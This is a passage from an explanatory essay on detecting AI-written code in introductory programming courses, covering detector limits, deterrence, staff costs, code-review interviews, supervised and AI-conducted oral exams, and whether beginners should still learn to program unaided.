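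The limit matters more for very short exercises, which leave little room for generated and student code to differ, and for students who disguise generated code. Better models won't automatically write more like beginners, since more skilled code may well be easier to tell apart from a CS1 student's. But they are likely to be better at imitating a beginner when asked.

### Does a whole semester of work help?

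Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector rarely has to rely on one text. For example, it can use hundreds of posts to judge whether a social media account is a bot. If the distance for a single text is above 0, however small, the distance for a collection approaches 1 as the collection grows.

The number of texts needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving the distance requires about four times as many. In one experiment, judging two texts from the same source instead of one raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. These results are consistent with the limit, which also applies to collections, but they make it less discouraging.

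If a student has a model do all 13 exercises in a semester, each like the one with three solutions, solution A will appear at least ten times with a probability of 75%, compared with 17% for a student working alone. The distance between the model's answers and the student's rises from 0.2 for one exercise to 0.58 for all 13.

However, the teacher would have to flag only students with 12 or 13 A's to keep wrong flags close to 1%. This would catch 23% of the students who delegated everything. Catching 90% would take about 70 exercises, or about 300 if students delegated half of their work at random. A course with longer assignments would need far fewer.

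The calculation also ignores students' habits. Someone who always prefers solution A will submit it 13 times without any help. Chakraborty and colleagues show that detection requires more texts when the texts depend on one another, but that doesn't solve this problem, because a larger collection can show that a student writes like the model without showing whether the model wrote the work.

Evidence of cheating adds up faster when honest students are very unlikely to produce it. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) plants changes in the questions to steer models towards particular wrong answers. It reports catching at least 95% of blind copying over an assignment while flagging fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest students. The figure for honest students depends on the researchers' assumptions about the mistakes students make.

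A teacher could also analyze the whole class's work together. Ren and colleagues tested a method that starts with texts known to be human and a mixed, unlabelled batch of new ones. It learns to flag as much of the new batch as it can without flagging the known human texts. If many people use the same model or the same way of disguising its output, their texts form a group that stands out.

This method found 99% of the disguised text in the last round of the game, but its overall accuracy implies that it also wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences. In a course, it might flag honest students who used a technique that last year's class hadn't learned.

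### When does a detector deter?

A detector that catches few students could still be useful if it deters others from cheating. In an invented example, an assignment takes six hours of honest work, and a student considers getting caught as bad as losing 20 hours. Her expected loss in hours is the time she spends on the assignment plus 20 times the probability that she is caught.

| Choice | Time spent | Risk of getting caught | Expected cost |
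|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do the work | 6 hours | 0% | 6 hours |
| Delegate without disguise | 0 hours | 50% | 10 hours |
| Delegate and disguise | 2 hours | 10% | 4 hours |

The detector makes it a bad choice for the student to submit a model's code undisguised, but submitting disguised code still saves her two hours. To deter her from that, the detector would have to be good enough that disguising the code took more than four hours or left more than a 20% risk of being caught. The detector still has some effect, because without it she could have submitted the model's code without spending any time or taking any risk.

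With the same detector, a strong student who could finish the assignment in three hours would do better to work honestly. A struggling student who needs 12 hours would still gain by submitting a model's solution, even without disguising it, so the students who most need the practice are the hardest to deter.

Wrong flags weaken deterrence, because a student who may be punished anyway has less to gain from honesty. Her choice depends on how much delegation increases her risk of punishment. In the example, undisguised delegation has to raise that risk by more than 30 percentage points, or 6/20, before honest work becomes the better choice. If every flag led to a penalty, a detector that relies only on the finished program could raise the risk by no more than TV. On an exercise with a TV of 0.2, such a detector could therefore deter her only if the penalty was worth more than 30 hours. Honest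 students who were wrongly flagged would face that harsher penalty too.

The risk of getting caught also depends on what the teacher can prove. If a detector flags 90% of disguised programs but only one flag in nine leads to a penalty, the risk is still 10%. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* presents a pessimistic view of deterrence because the teacher has no original program to show as proof.

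Students act on how likely they think they are to be caught, and some teachers try to influence that belief. *Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI* (2026), a study of online forums, quotes a teacher who opened a Word document that looked empty, revealed hidden text in it and told the class that AI tools could leave traces in many ways. Such a warning takes almost no effort, but it will probably lose its effect if students keep getting away with cheating.

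*Understanding Students' Rationales for AI-Mediated Cheating* (2026) reports that many instructors think students weigh reward against risk, cheating on assignments where the reward is high and detection is unlikely. But the instructors also describe students who are anxious about their ability or misunderstand the rules. A slightly higher risk of detection may do little to deter students who are panicking or don't know they are cheating. The study reports what instructors believe, not what students said about themselves.

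### Who pays for the contest?

Keeping a detector up to date takes more staff time than computing time. Ren and colleagues trained one of theirs in about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. Staff then have to check whether the detector still works on honest students' programs and review what it flags. The review took the Purdue staff about 24 hours for one semester, and preparing a misconduct case takes more time still.

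Detector companies can spread the cost of retraining over many customers. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) presents a free online detector that its developers plan to retrain regularly for new models. But teachers still have to test the detector on programs from their own courses after every update.

Students trying to avoid detection can also share the work. A disguise that defeats a popular detector works for everyone until the detector is updated, and some services sell disguises. Each student still has to make sure the disguised program runs, which is usually much less work than proving that a student cheated, though one who doesn't understand the code may be unable to repair it.

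The companies that make the models can unintentionally disrupt detection when they change a model's style, either to please users or as a side effect of other improvements. Teachers and honest students bear the consequences. Watermarking is the main way these companies could take on some of the burden, but watermarks work poorly on short programs.

Teachers do have one advantage. A student can't change a program after the deadline, but the teacher can check it again with a newer detector, at least until grades are final. A student who used GPT-5.4 in March might go unnoticed that month but be flagged in May. A late flag is harder to resolve, though, because an interview about the program will be less informative by then.

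## Which assessments work without a detector?

Teachers don't have to keep up with every new model if a generated program earns few marks by itself. Some let students write their homework however they like and then ask them to explain it. Others base most of the grade on supervised exams. Either way, students who didn't write their own homework may get a low mark without anyone having to prove misconduct. But these methods need staff and rooms, and a student who can explain a program may not be able to write one.

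### Fifteen minutes with a teaching assistant

In autumn 2025, the 96 students in a CS1 course at Utah State University could use AI freely on their programming assignments. After each weekly deadline, they had 48 hours to meet a teaching assistant for 15 minutes and explain their program. According to *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews*, this code review was worth 70% of the assignment's mark and the program 30%. A student who submitted a perfect AI-generated program but couldn't explain any of it would get at most 30%.

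The assistants followed a script. They first kept the code hidden while the student summarised the task and described the solution in plain English. Then they opened the program, asked the student to match each part of a written plan to a part of the code, and ran some tests.

Pasted text made up 68.1% of the characters students entered, up from 61.0% a year earlier, when the course banned AI. Students made about as many pastes as before, so the pastes must have been larger on average. The time they spent and the number of keys they pressed did not change significantly. The logs don't show where the pasted text came from, but the researchers suspect that some of it was AI-generated even during the ban.

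The course gave the same two supervised exams in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the scores did not differ significantly. On the first exam, the 2025 students did about 2% better than each earlier class. On the second, they did 0.15% worse than the 2023 class and 1.8% better than the 2024 class. Judging by the published test statistics, a drop of more than about 3% is unlikely. But the exams had only multiple-choice and drag-and-drop questions, so they don't show whether students could still write a program alone.

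The course also switched to a flipped classroom that autumn, in which students watch lectures at home and do exercises in class, and it cancelled one of the three weekly classes to make time for the reviews. Flipped classrooms tend to improve learning slightly, so the new format could have hidden a small loss caused by AI use, and the study can't separate the two effects.

Most students liked the reviews. In a survey, 90% said the reviews motivated them to understand their code, and 72% wanted the course to keep them. Of the 92 students who described what they disliked, 31 made the most common complaint, that some assistants asked harder questions or marked more harshly than others. One student reported a review that lasted an hour and 20 minutes. Students also disliked getting no marks for an assignment if they missed its review, a rule the course has since dropped.

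At 15 minutes each, 96 reviews take 24 hours a week, or just over two hours for each of the 11 assistants. The course has since extended the reviews to more than 200 students without adding assistants, which more than doubles the load.

At Utah State, a student loses marks for a poor explanation but isn't accused of cheating because of it. Honest students who program better than they explain still lose marks, but they know in advance what the review will test and can practise for it.

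### Moving the marks to supervised exams

A course can also give homework less weight and rely on exams. *The Impact of Guided GenAI Use and Paper-Based Testing on Student Engagement* (Zobaed, Stone and Paranjpe, 2026) describes an introductory Python course with 19 students at the University of Maryland Eastern Shore. The first three tests were online, supervised only by proctoring software, which students had worked out how to get around. From week eight, students took the tests on paper in class, after staff had collected their devices.

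The average score fell about 20%, from 91.7 on the last online test to 73.6 on the first paper test. It then rose with every test and reached 89.7 on the fifth. Zobaed and colleagues conclude that cheating had inflated the online scores and that students then began to learn the material.

Cheating probably explains some of the drop, but students also had no compiler during the paper tests. The markers ignored small typing errors, which only partly makes up for this. In week eight, the course also began requiring students to use AI as a tutor. This may have helped scores recover, and so may practice at writing code by hand.

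Scores on the last online test did not predict final exam results (a correlation of −0.19), while the average of the five paper tests did (0.74). This is consistent with inflated online scores, but an average of five tests normally predicts better than a single test, and the final was also supervised.

The best-known case is Roberto Serrano's economics course at Brown, where the average fell from 96 on the take-home midterm to 48 on the supervised final. Gioino (2026), in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*, reports that the average in earlier years had been between 65 and 80, and that Serrano had made this midterm harder than usual. When the graders gave ChatGPT the questions, it produced an unnecessarily complicated proof that also appeared in dozens of students' answers.

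After Serrano confronted the class, 27 of the 86 students left before the final, including 22 who had full marks on the midterm. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* reports that 18 dropped the course and nine missed the exam. The final exam average of 48 percent therefore leaves out many of the students with the highest midterm marks.

Serrano cancelled the midterm and made the final worth 80% of the grade, so he didn't have to decide which students had cheated. Honest students who had earned high midterm marks lost them. Serrano has now stopped setting take-home exams, and weekly homework no longer counts towards the grade. Students therefore have no reason to cheat on homework, but they also have less reason to complete it.

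### Oral exams conducted by AI

Oral exams take a lot of staff time. Sarne and colleagues cite an introductory course in which 21 staff spent about 180 hours in total giving 628 students two five-minute exams each, or about 17 minutes of work per student for ten minutes of questions. Several universities have therefore tried using a language model to ask the questions.

The Bar-Ilan system asks each student three questions about their own code. It scores each answer from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more leads to a harder question, and a score of 2.5 or less leads to an easier one. A second AI agent marks the transcript without direct access to the code, and a third marks the code without seeing the transcript. The transcript mark counts for 75% of the grade.

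*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes spoken exams given in a course on managing AI products at New York University's Stern School of Business. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) reports a trial of typed exams in a small AI literacy course at the University of Illinois.

| | Bar-Ilan | NYU Stern | Illinois |
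|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 247 | 36, then 37 | 11 |
| Format | Typed, 16 minutes | Spoken, 22–30 minutes on average | Typed, about 20–30 minutes |
| AI cost per exam | At most US$1.37 | US$0.29–0.96 for marking, about US$3.40 with voice at full price | US$0.27 |
| Setting | Locked-down computer, cameras | At home, students record themselves | Mostly unsupervised |
| Counted towards the grade | Yes | Yes | No |

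For comparison, Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human examiners would have cost about US$750 for the first class, or US$21 per student. The AI systems also take staff time. A teaching assistant at Bar-Ilan spent about 80 hours building the system and 40 hours running it, while human examiners would have needed about 146 hours just to ask the questions.

None of the three studies shows that AI marks agree with those of independent human examiners. The Bar-Ilan study did not include this comparison. At NYU, the instructor and a teaching assistant marked all 36 exams from the first class, and the instructor gave higher marks than the AI's final ones. The instructor accepted most of the lower marks after reading the AI's evidence, but that judgment was no longer independent. Ipeirotis and Rizakos report high agreement, but it is between three language models that had read each other's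 assessments.

At Illinois, a second AI grader gave the same grade as the original in 35% of cases. The original had given the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, and the second gave it to two. Challen and Zilles traced the difference mainly to answers in which the student repeated a point the interviewer had hinted at. When the two researchers graded ten of the transcripts themselves, they agreed with each other on only six.

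Human examiners are therefore an imperfect standard too. In the course with 628 students, the correlation between a student's two oral exams was 0.34. At Bar-Ilan it was 0.31, although marking the same transcript again usually changed the score by only a point or two. A student may understand one assignment better than another, so the low correlations may not mean the marks were wrong, but they are a good reason not to base a grade on one short conversation.

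The systems also made mistakes that a human examiner probably wouldn't. In the first NYU class, the AI examiner asked several questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns, which fell to 11% after the researchers added a software check. It interrupted students who were silent for five seconds. When told to choose one of eight case studies at random, it chose the same one in six of the first seven exams, so students could have told classmates which one to expect. It spoke in a clone of a professor's voice, which some students found aggressive.

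At Bar-Ilan, the AI code reviewer took marks off in 148 of 216 reviews for a fault in a file that staff had supplied. The course gave the marks back to everyone affected. Teaching assistants also upheld all five appeals against oral marks. An error that affects most of a class is easier to notice and correct than harsh marking by one examiner among 11, but wrong marks for a single student may go unnoticed unless the student appeals.

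Students can also cheat in these exams. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that neither the transcript nor the video would expose a fluent student who used an earpiece to hear and repeat another AI system's answers. Bar-Ilan reduced this risk by holding the exams in a room on campus. No staff were present, but the instructor checked samples of the camera footage.

### What these tests cost students

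In the first NYU class, 83% of the students who answered a survey found the AI exam more stressful than a written one. The share fell to 63% in the second class, after the researchers fixed some of the problems. Some students with anxiety-related accommodations said they found the AI exam less stressful than an ordinary exam.

Spoken exams can disadvantage students who stutter, need more time to form an answer or are speaking a second language. Ipeirotis and Rizakos recommend adjustable pacing, an ungraded practice run and a typed alternative. But typed exams could disadvantage slow typists. At Bar-Ilan, students who wrote more got higher marks, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.44, though this may be because longer answers showed more understanding. The university let students choose between Hebrew and English and gave those entitled to extra time 19 minutes instead of 16. The Utah State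 researchers have not yet studied how their reviews affect anxious or disabled students.

A timed exam also can't replace a large project. Students can't design a program, find out that the design doesn't work and rebuild it in 45 minutes. Serrano similarly valued take-home exams because they allowed harder questions. A course can keep the project and add an oral exam, as at NYU, where students had to justify the decisions in their final projects. The oral exam tests whether students understand the work, but a model may still have done most of it.

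### Should students still learn to program unaided?

*Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a CS1 course at the University of California, San Diego, that changes both what students learn and how they are tested. Its 556 students worked with GitHub Copilot from the first week. The course spends less time on writing code from scratch and more on dividing a problem into parts, reading code, testing it and finding mistakes.

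Students used Copilot to build three large projects on topics that interested them, but these made up only 10% of the grade. Exams made up 55%. On the supervised final exam, questions on reading, testing and debugging code counted for 70% of the marks, writing code without Copilot for 15%, and solving a larger problem with it for 15%.

The final included seven questions from an international study of earlier CS1 courses. The San Diego students did about as well as the international average, and 11% better on a question that asked them to explain code in plain English. But all seven questions tested reading code rather than writing it. The San Diego students might also have beaten the average after a traditional course, so the comparison can't rule out that they learned less than they would have in one.

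About a quarter of the students who answered the surveys felt they relied on Copilot too much. One wrote, "I struggle to code without Copilot." Others thought it unfair to learn with a tool they couldn't use in most of the exams.

Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander students scored 8.4 points lower on exams than other students, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as income and programming experience. There was no significant gap on projects. Vadaparty and colleagues see this as a reason to use more projects, but most project marks were so high that they could hardly show differences in what students had learned.

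Vadaparty and colleagues think that writing code from scratch matters less now that models can do it. Students who don't have to write every line can build larger and more realistic programs in their first course. Vadaparty and colleagues also point out that nobody would worry about students relying too much on a debugger. But unlike a debugger, which helps programmers find mistakes, Copilot can write the program for the student.

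Anne Rogers, who designed the introductory computing sequence at the University of Chicago, defends a ban on AI in beginners' courses. She told The Chicago Maroon that AI "gets in the way of students actually learning anything" at that stage, but she does not object to colleagues allowing it in advanced courses. The introductory course now uses handwritten tests in class.

Both sides want graduates who can tell whether a program is correct, but they disagree about whether students can learn this mainly by reading and testing a model's code or must first write a lot of their own. San Diego's results don't settle the question, because its students also practised without Copilot, and about half of their grade came from exam questions they had to answer without it. Vadaparty and colleagues themselves suggest that writing code may help beginners understand what a program does as it runs.

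Which assessment a course needs depends on what students should learn to do. If they should be able to program unaided, a code review isn't enough, and they also need to write code under supervision, preferably on a computer where they can run it. If they should be able to direct a model and check its work, they should have a model in at least part of the exam. A department also has to consider the next course, because students who have hardly written code from scratch in CS1 will struggle in a CS2 course that expects it.
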